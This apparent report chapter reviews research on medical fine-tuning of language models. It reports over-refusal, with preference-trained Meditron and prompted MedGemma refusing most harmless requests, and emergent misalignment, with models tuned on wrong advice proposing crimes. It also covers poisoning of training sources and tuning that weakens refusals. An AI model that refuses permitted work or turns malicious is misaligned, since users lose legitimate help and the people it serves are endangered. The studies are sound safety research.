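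## Can tuning make a model invent facts, forget them or sound too sure?

Developers tune a model on a knowledge base partly to teach it new facts. Since 2024, several experiments have found that a model that learns them this way also starts to get facts wrong that it previously got right. Researchers count these errors as hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. A diagnostic model might learn the signs of a rare disease but start making mistakes about common ones. Most of the evidence comes from trivia questions and invented biographies, so it applies only partly to medicine.

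### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

The experiment that most later work builds on comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before any tuning, the model answered each question 170 times. Ten of these were its most probable answers, each after a different set of worked examples, and the other 160 were random samples from its less certain answers. Gekhman and colleagues then sorted the facts into four groups:

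| Group | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the correct answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County. The model's answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so this fact counted as unknown.

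Gekhman and colleagues tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%. A model that has learned everything would score 36.4%, slightly below the formula's starting value of 36.9%.

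Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 epochs, the model correctly answered 55.8% of test questions on highly known facts, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training set, so training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded a company.

Stopping early, after 5 to 10 epochs, avoided nearly all of this harm, but only because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Many medical projects stop even earlier, as Chen and colleagues did with HuatuoGPT-o1. The experiment used one model and one-line answers, and Gekhman and colleagues say their advice still needs testing on longer texts.

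### A controlled study with invented people

When a study uses real facts, nobody can be certain which ones the model saw in its original training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a subject of study and a university. They first trained the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on short biographies of about 2,000 of these people. They then used facts about half of this group for tuning, as known facts, and kept the other half only for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

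The baseline model trained for three epochs on questions about known people. In each of four variants, the researchers replaced one type of fact, such as year of birth, with facts about the new people. They then asked about the people reserved for testing, whom the model had learned about before tuning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Type of fact taught with new people | Same type, baseline | Same type, variant | Real-world trivia, baseline | Real-world trivia, variant |
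|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 54.9 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Year of death | 65.0 | 32.2 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Subject of study | 51.9 | 24.4 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 14.3 |

After a typical amount of training, accuracy on the affected type of fact more than halved in every case. Accuracy on the other three types, for which the model still trained on known people, fell by at most a few points. Accuracy on the affected type fell less when the training data kept some known examples of that type, and fell sharply when it kept none, even if there were few new facts.

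Continued pretraining also caused heavy forgetting once it made enough updates to the weights. On the original small data set, teaching new birth years this way lowered accuracy on old ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 13.0%.

Medical developers rarely create such extreme conditions. A base model has probably learned from the web many of the facts in exam questions and textbooks. The closest medical match would be a data set in which a whole category of facts is new to the model, such as one hospital's own codes or the doses of drugs released after the base model was trained.

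### Why new facts disturb old ones

One explanation is imitation. Every training example rewards the model for a definite answer, even when it has no basis for one, so it may learn to answer confidently regardless of what it knows. Another is that a model has limited capacity, so new facts replace old ones. A third is interference. The same weights store many facts, so adding one alters others stored in a similar way.

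*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, April 2026) tested these explanations by teaching models that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally new to the model, and it learned both completely. After it was taught a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points when the names looked real and by no more than 4 points when they were codes.

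If imitation or lack of room caused the harm, the two kinds of name should be similarly harmful, so the result favours interference. With 10,000 facts, the loss was larger when the new names were more similar to real ones in the model's internal representation. It was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of code and name, and 10.3 for the most realistic names.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a table that links each name to an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan a little towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. The total push on an old fact grows roughly as follows:

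disturbance ∝ learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared overlap ÷ size of the representation)

The overlap measures how similar the new names are to the old one. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead over the next-best answer, so it loses weakly held facts first. According to the formula, a hundred times as many new facts make the disturbance ten times as large. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to predict which facts will be affected most, not the exact losses.

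If interference is the main cause, medicine may be especially prone to it. Names such as hypokalaemia and hyperkalaemia (too little and too much potassium in the blood) differ by two letters, and the conditions need opposite treatments. However, Kaplan and colleagues did not test disease names.

Dang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the model's attention to the words of the question. After tuning on information about new people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer and relied more on the rest of the question. Accuracy fell along with the weight on the name. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell two and a half times as much on similarly worded questions with a different meaning as on differently worded questions with the same meaning. Exam questions share many stock phrases, such as "What is the most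 likely diagnosis?", so errors could spread among them in the same way.

Weaker attention may be a symptom and not the root cause. When Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, the model lost as many old facts as under full tuning. But Dang and colleagues reduced the errors by holding attention steady during training, so attention probably contributes to them.

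### Remedies and what they cost

Kaplan and colleagues tested two main remedies. The first, called self-distillation, trains the model against its own earlier outputs:

1. The model trains for one epoch on facts it already knows, to learn the question format.
2. The program saves a frozen copy of the model at this point.
3. Training continues on known and new facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities drift away from those of the frozen copy.

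The second remedy is to freeze part of the model. The table shows results for the smallest model they tested, with 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts. The last column covers known facts that were not in the training set, and all figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | New facts | Old facts, not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
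| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of full tuning | 91 |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This suits a developer who wants to change the format or tone, but not one who wants to teach the model from a knowledge base. Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, but it takes extra computing because it compares the model's outputs with the frozen copy's throughout training. LoRA, which many small medical projects use, did not prevent forgetting. Accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84% at every rank that Kaplan and colleagues tried.

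Self-distillation and training only the attention layers also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, which contain facts only incidentally. Ordinary tuning lowered accuracy on old facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. Self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and slightly improved the answers. Training only the attention layers raised it to 86.0% but improved the answers less. The loss from ordinary tuning was far smaller than with pure trivia, and the loss from mixed medical data might fall in between. All of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer.

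Dang and colleagues' method, KnownPatch, saves a batch of facts the model already knows for the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the material, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even putting 5% at the end worked better than shuffling the same examples through the training. The method adds little work to training, but a developer must first find out which facts the model knows. The main comparisons measure accuracy on old facts, so they do not show how many new ones the model kept.

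Another option is to teach the model to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues took the training facts the model didn't already know and replaced their answers with "I don't know". Of every 100 test questions, the ordinary model got 43 right and 57 wrong. The retrained model got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer 41. A doctor might well prefer the retrained model, since it gave seven fewer right answers but 35 fewer wrong ones.

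*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tuned three models with 7 billion weights each to explain medical terms, using either Wikipedia articles or the model's own explanations. Based on the model's internal activity, a small classifier predicted which claims in those explanations were false and removed them. Tuning on the models' own filtered text worked better, although that text contained more errors than Wikipedia. For Llama 2, the matching Wikipedia article supported 33% of claims before tuning, 49% after tuning on the articles and 65% after tuning on the model's own text.

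But the answers shrank from about 68 claims to 9. Supported claims per answer fell from roughly 23 to 6, and unsupported ones fell from 46 to 3. The tuned model also declined to explain 17.5% of the terms. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from saying less, though the comparison between the two kinds of training text controlled for length.

### Evidence from models tuned for a field

Tests of specialised models isolate the effect of new facts less cleanly. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 2 7B on the documentation of a software library, which was probably new to the model. GPT-4 marked 18% of the tuned model's answers wrong, although the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Another 38% were correct but included extra details, and answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the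 reference answers. They conclude that the model recalled and reasoned about the new material unreliably. The study is weak evidence about medicine because its subject is software, the model is old, and extra details are not necessarily false.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that general models gave hallucination-free answers in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for medical models, although the two groups were about equally accurate on ordinary tests. *MedHallu* (2025) found that general models were also better than medical models at detecting hallucinated medical answers. Neither result shows that tuning caused the difference, because the models also differ in age and size.

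Heavy tuning on medical questions may also make a model worse at using the text it is given. In 2025, Yang, Chen and colleagues gave models open-book versions of Chinese medical exams (*Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise*). Each prompt contained the passage needed for the answer, among notes on unrelated conditions. The best of the six medical models scored 34.7%, below the worst of the five general models, which scored 37.5%.

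This comparison overstates the damage because the general models included GPT-4 and other large commercial systems, and because the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model added an explanation when told to give only the letter. HuatuoGPT-II, an earlier model in the HuatuoGPT series, scored 4.7% largely because of this marking rule.

A second experiment used the same base model throughout. Yang and colleagues tuned four sizes of Qwen1.5 on mixtures of general and medical data. As the medical share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell for every size:

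| Model | 10% medical | 50% medical | 90% medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 39.0 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 52.5 | 51.1 | 49.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 63.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 68.8 | 68.1 | 64.9 |

A loss of three to five points is modest but consistent. Yang and colleagues explain that medical examples are short and uniform, so the model gets little practice with long or varied text. They suggest tuning on equal parts of general and medical data. Their example prompt is only a few hundred words long, and a hospital record can be far longer. The test therefore measures whether a model can find one relevant passage among distractions, which matters for retrieval, but it does not show how much worse a tuned model would read a complete record.

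### When the stated confidence is too high

A wrong diagnosis does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose that a model gives 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 20 points, and the model is overconfident. To get one figure for a whole test, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and average the gaps:

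calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the band × gap in the band)

If the model gives another 100 diagnoses with 60% confidence and 55 are right, the gap in that band is 5 points. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 points.

Overconfidence is common in all kinds of models. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models usually give confidence scores of 80 to 100 out of 100, and small models do so whether or not their answers are correct.

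Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, examined in September 2026 whether medical tuning makes this worse. They compared UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's general version of the same model. In the first test, the models chose the meaning of a term in a hospital note, such as "hydromyelia", from five definitions. In the second, they judged whether a word in a note was a technical term that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the words were. These are the percentages of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

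| Test | Questions | General Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 76.1 (73.8 to 78.2) | 74.1 (71.8 to 76.3) |
| Recognising technical terms | 2,990 | 58.8 (57.0 to 60.6) | 53.1 (51.3 to 54.9) |

The intervals overlap on the first test, so only the second shows a clear difference. On the second test, UltraMedical got 368 words wrong that the general model got right, and 367 of these errors were ordinary words that it labelled technical. Where the two models disagreed, UltraMedical's average lead for one option over the other was equivalent to about 95% confidence, compared with 84% for the general model. On both tests, UltraMedical was most clearly overconfident when its confidence was high.

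Keng and Sun also traced which parts of each model contributed to the answers. Medical tuning had mostly left the knowledge in the same places but gave more influence to a few parts that favoured technical readings. Reducing their influence closed the gap with the general model, so UltraMedical had probably not lost the knowledge.

This study is more relevant than the trivia experiments because it used medical text, but it compared only one pair of models and tested vocabulary, not diagnosis. It also took the model's answers from the probabilities of single letters, which left no room for reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (2026) found that UltraMedical scored 61.2% on MedQA and the general Llama 69.5% when each could answer only with a letter, and warns that this format disadvantages models trained to explain their answers.

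Medical tuning does not always make a model overconfident. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, and the two biomedical models were not consistently better than the general ones at signalling uncertainty. The most reliable signal came from asking the same question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied. This worked even for small models but required generating ten times as much text. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration.

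A developer can correct the average error in a model's confidence with little computation by using temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. If two diagnoses have raw scores of 2.2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 90%. Dividing both scores by 2.6 lowers it to 70% without changing the ranking. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in two open models. But a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every diagnosis is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check.

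### Questions that have no answer

MetaMedQA tests whether a model recognises when it cannot answer. Griot and colleagues built it in 2025 from MedQA questions, some of which they altered. According to Warner and colleagues, it adds "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer" to the usual four options. Of its 1,373 questions, 115 have no correct option among the original four, and for another 162 the right response is "I don't know". Some of these questions are malformed, and 100 are about an organ that does not exist.

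The overall score is a poor measure of whether a model recognises unanswerable questions, which is what the test was mainly built to find. A model that answered every ordinary question correctly but never recognised an unanswerable one would still score 80%. Medmarks uses only this overall accuracy.

Two studies in 2026 reported the parts separately for OpenAI's general models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) covers the first two models in the table, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested the third. All figures are percentages:

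| Model | Overall accuracy | Average confidence | "I don't know" chosen when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.4 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 91.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 97.3 | 8.6 |

GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for only 14 of the 162 questions, and it gave 180 of its 237 wrong answers with at least 90% confidence. It is newer than GPT-5.5, so general progress does not reliably fix the problem. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, because those in the first study also included a question about whether the models needed more information, which could have prompted them to look for gaps.

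Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options and writes no text. Its calibration error on MetaMedQA was 6.3 points, compared with 14.6 for GPT-6 Sol, but it chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of the questions that required it. When only the most confident half or so of each model's answers were counted, GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate as Jev.

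Neither study included a medically tuned model. Tuning could plausibly make this weakness worse, since most training sets pair every question with an answer. Gekhman and colleagues tried the obvious countermeasure, adding "I don't know" examples, but tested it only on trivia.

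## Can the training data make the model unsafe?

A tuned model can answer medical questions correctly and still be unsafe. Developers of general chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a way to poison someone without a doctor noticing. Medical tuning changes the same weights that produce these refusals, so it can unintentionally make the model less likely to refuse. Wrong advice in the training data, whether accidental or planted, can do further harm, and patient records carry separate risks.

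### Correct medical data can weaken refusals

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical queries. It has 110 queries in each of ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds discarded the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. Many of them resemble a clinical, teaching or forensic question, so a model cannot recognise them by tone alone. A judge model marked an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, and as actionable if it gave concrete steps. These are the percentages for some of the models:

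| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further general tuning | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical Finetuned | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Aloe-Beta 8B, medical, from Llama 3.1 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| UltraMedical 8B, medical, from Llama 3.1 | 61.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Aloe-Beta 7B, medical, from Qwen2.5 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
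| GPT-5.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The chat version of Llama gave unsafe answers to about 1.6% of the 1,100 queries, and UltraMedical to about 61%. Medical data alone cannot explain this difference, because another medical model from the same family gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, about the same as a Llama that had received more general tuning.

The choice of starting model probably matters. Some developers start from a model trained only to predict text, which has never learned to refuse harmful requests, as Aloe-Beta's developers did with Qwen2.5. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the chat version then makes it look as if fine-tuning removed safety training that the model never had. The medical Llama that stayed close to the chat version seems, from its name, to have been tuned from that version. The difference hardly matters to a hospital choosing a finished model, but it gives developers a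 reason to start from the chat version or add safety training afterwards.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, got a different result for UltraMedical. They had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each one 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. The violation rate is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to break at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

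The researchers compared each of the 14 medical models with its general counterpart. Seven were safer, and the medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion weights but safer with 27 billion.

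UltraMedical's opposite results may reflect how much room each test left for improvement. The chat version of Llama refused almost everything in MedHarm, so tuning could hardly make it safer. In the robot test, all 17 Llama models had violation rates above 60%, so there was much more room to improve. The robot also acts only on commands in a fixed format, so a tuned model that makes formatting errors might do less harm because its commands fail. Either way, a good result on one safety test is weak evidence about another. Among models with public weights, larger and newer ones were safer in the robot test, and size and release date predicted safety better than medical training did.

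Measuring one model before and after tuning avoids the problem of mismatched starting points. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) used LoRA to tune the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, which contains nothing harmful. The tuned model complied with 33% to 38% of the requests in three general collections of harmful prompts, compared with 7% before tuning in a separate series of runs. Tuning on school mathematics or general instructions did about as much damage, so the cause seems to be further training in general rather than the medical content.

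Asif and Mohammadi Amiri traced the damage inside the model. Earlier research had linked refusals to a few directions in a model's internal activity, which is the set of numbers it computes for each word. During ordinary tuning, the share of the change that ran along these directions grew from 12% to 46% over 1,000 steps. Their remedy leaves the base model's weights fixed, trains a small add-on that edits the internal activity, and penalises edits along the refusal directions:

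loss = loss on the task + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes interference with refusals. In one series of runs, the model complied with 41% of harmful requests when λ was 0, 12% when it was 0.1 and 7% when it was 0.5, while its score on ordinary tasks fell from 78.1 to 77.2 and then 74.9. After tuning on MedQA with this penalty, the model complied with 4% to 5% of harmful requests, and its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% for LoRA. That loss of accuracy is small for the safety gained. However, the medical experiment used only one model, and the harmful prompts were general, which may make them easier to refuse than MedHarm's.

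### The cost of refusing too much

A developer can also restore refusals after tuning through preference training, in which the model sees good and bad answers to the same request and learns to make the good ones more likely. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models, including Meditron-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical pretraining. The study used CARES, a collection of about 18,000 synthetic medical prompts in four nearly equal groups, from harmless to highly harmful. The models earned points for answering harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones, with some credit for cautious answers.

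After one round of training, Meditron's safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81. But the share of harmless prompts that it refused or hedged on rose from 17% to 79%. The score hides this problem because only a quarter of the prompts are harmless, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.75. Nghiem and colleagues also define a combined measure for choosing between versions of a model:

overall = 0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − share of harmless prompts wrongly refused)

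By this measure, Meditron got worse, falling from 0.67 to 0.57. The general Llama 8B gained less in safety, from 0.63 to 0.71, but without the same surge in wrong refusals. Meditron had graded its own answers during training, and its grades understated how strict it was becoming. Using a small Llama as the judge partly corrected this, so developers who let a tuned model supervise its own safety training should check it against an outside judge.

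Separate filters, which block dangerous queries before they reach the model, have a similar drawback. Li and colleagues tested four of them on the 1,100 dangerous queries in MedHarm and on 1,000 harmless exam questions. Three filters blocked between 1,044 and 1,085 of the dangerous queries, but also 38 to 74 of the harmless questions. OpenAI's filter blocked only two harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous queries. If one question in 1,000 at a hospital is dangerous, a filter that blocks 7.4% of harmless questions would block about 74 of them for each dangerous one. Users whose questions are blocked also get no safe advice. With the strictest filter, Llama's unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but its score for giving safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3.

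The easiest remedy is to remind the model in the prompt to act responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 least safe models in the robot test, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also raised the small MedGemma's refusal rate for harmless orders from 7.0% to 96.3%.

### Wrong advice can spread beyond medicine

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A few months later, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on wrong medical advice can have the same effect.

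The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They made three sets of answers for each field, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong, and tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They tested the copies on 44 unrelated or loosely related prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

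In every field, training on wrong advice caused misalignment and training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong ones, which is a concern because reviewers are more likely to miss them. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the model saw no wrong answers except its own.

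Wang and colleagues attribute this to characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens a careless or malicious character because this makes the advice more probable and so lowers the loss, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. They used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable theme. One feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. When they amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they suppressed it in the tuned models, misalignment fell. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they do not show that the feature is the only cause.

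No one would tune a diagnostic model entirely on wrong advice, so it matters how much of it makes a model unsafe. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health answers in its tuning data were subtly wrong. The internal feature linked to this misalignment was already more active when only 5% were wrong, although behavioural tests did not yet detect a problem. Developers could monitor such features as an early warning, but only if they have access to the model's internal activity.

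Correct data can also reverse the effect. The OpenAI team further tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. The team recommends checking the data used near the end of training most carefully.

### How far the finding holds for medical models

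Later experiments suggest that training on reckless medical advice is especially likely to make a model misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code and then on reckless medical advice. Only two models became consistently misaligned after the code, but all 12 did after the medical advice. Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment. This is a problem for developers because larger base models usually diagnose better.

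Schreiber and Goldstein found that when models were trained on medical advice, stopping early could not prevent misalignment in any of them while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through learning the task, whereas models trained on code had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. The medical results therefore do not support the researchers' argument that misalignment mostly comes from training for too long and that early stopping prevents it. Early stopping did help with a separate problem, a general loss of truthfulness, which affected seven of the 12 models and was avoidable in four of the six cases analysed.

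Part of the difference between code and medicine may come from the test, in which the models complete sentences on subjects such as harm and human safety. These subjects are closely related to reckless advice about patients, so a model that has learned only to be careless about health would score badly without having become malicious in general.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) examined which wrong answers make a model misaligned. They trained models, mostly one with 7 billion weights, on wrong advice about careers, cars and education. That model gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time after training on about 5,900 wrong answers about careers, and at roughly the same rate after training on a random 5% of them, or about 300. This does not contradict the 25% threshold for GPT-4o, because the 300 wrong answers were the whole training set, with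 no correct answers mixed in.

Some examples mattered much more than others. Removing a random fifth of the wrong answers changed almost nothing, while removing the fifth that a statistical method rated most influential lowered the rate to 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing only part of the bad data may therefore achieve little or even raise the rate. On the easier task of separating good from bad advice in a half-and-half mixture, an existing safety classifier was almost perfect, although subtle medical errors would probably be harder to detect.

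Mixing in ordinary data seems to reduce misalignment, at least on the surface. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, on an even mix of bad medical advice and ordinary conversations and found negligible misalignment. The models' small size may explain some of this. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which, after training on medical data, about 42% of answers from a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 were misaligned, compared with at most 9% from the 8-billion-weight version.

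Dilution may also hide the problem instead of removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work from the same year in which, after harmless data was added or used for further tuning, misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but remained on prompts that resembled the training data. In a medical model, those prompts would be patients' and doctors' questions, so a developer who tests only with general prompts could miss the misalignment where it matters most.

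These experiments used deliberately bad advice, whereas the errors in real medical training sets are mostly unintentional mistakes by a teacher model, like those that MedThink's teacher probably made. It is not known whether unintentional mistakes change a model's broader behavior as deliberate ones do. The OpenAI experiments do not settle this, because GPT-4o wrote its wrong answers on request.

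### False facts planted in the sources

An attacker may be able to make a model give wrong medical advice by planting misinformation in web text that developers collect for training. To measure the possible damage, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made the models more likely to produce harmful medical content. With false claims about vaccines, harmful content rose by 4.8%.

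The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because the false claims concerned a few subjects and benchmark questions cover all of medicine. If 10 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions concerned vaccines and planted claims made a model get half of them wrong, its score would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model recognises the right option, not what it writes when a patient asks an open question.

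Alber and colleagues' remedy checks each answer after the model has written it:

1. A program picks out the medical terms in the answer and the relations between them, for example that a drug treats a disease.
2. It looks for each of these relations in a biomedical knowledge graph.
3. If the graph contains no match, the program flags the passage as possible misinformation.

This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The researchers also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flagged passages that are really harmful:

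F1 = 2 × caught × correct flags ÷ (caught + correct flags)

The precision works out to about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The share of false alarms would be larger in a hospital, where harmful passages are probably rarer than in the test.

The check works whatever the cause of the error, so it would also catch some ordinary hallucinations. But because it relies on the graph, it would flag a true statement about a new drug as misinformation until someone updated the graph, and it would accept errors already in the graph, like the metformin entry in CMeKG. It also cannot detect a correct fact applied to the wrong patient.

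The study trained models from scratch, whereas most medical developers tune an existing model. Their models inherit any false claims planted in the base model's training text, which the developers usually cannot inspect. Their own data are easier to inspect but much smaller, so each false entry makes up a larger share. One altered example among 20,000 is 0.005%, five times the share in the *Nature Medicine* experiment, although the number of false examples may matter more than the share. A developer can reduce the risk by taking entries only from sources with a known editor, keeping a dated copy of each version, and comparing each new version with the last before training on it.

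### Patient records that a model can repeat

Models sometimes memorise training text word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Some passages had appeared in only one document. Later work by Carlini's group found that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the data. Both findings matter for tuning on patient records, because hospitals copy the same notes from one visit to the next, and every extra epoch shows the model each record again.

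The most direct test on medical records was more reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database, then tried to recover patients' names and the conditions linked to them. Simple methods could not meaningfully extract this information, but the researchers warned that more sophisticated ones might. BERT is also far smaller than current models and fills in missing words instead of writing text, so the result offers little assurance about a modern model tuned on the same notes.

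Removing names and other identifying details before training is the obvious first step, followed by removing duplicates. Neither is a guarantee, since an unusual combination of age, disease and date can identify a patient without a name. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. The training program caps the influence of each record and adds random noise, so that for any possible outcome of training:

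probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

With ε = 1, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, which protects the patient well. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, so the formal guarantee is weak. A strict version of the guarantee never allows these limits to be exceeded, but the version that developers normally use for training allows a tiny chance of it.

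Stronger privacy requires more noise, which obscures rare patterns first. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell more for groups that were scarce in the training data. They did not test diagnosis, but in medicine the same effect would reduce accuracy more for patients with rare diseases and for minorities, for whom models often have too few examples already.

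### Patients whom the data describe badly

An average score can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the test set, and 80% of all other patients. Its overall accuracy is 79%, and a developer who looks only at that number will see almost nothing wrong.

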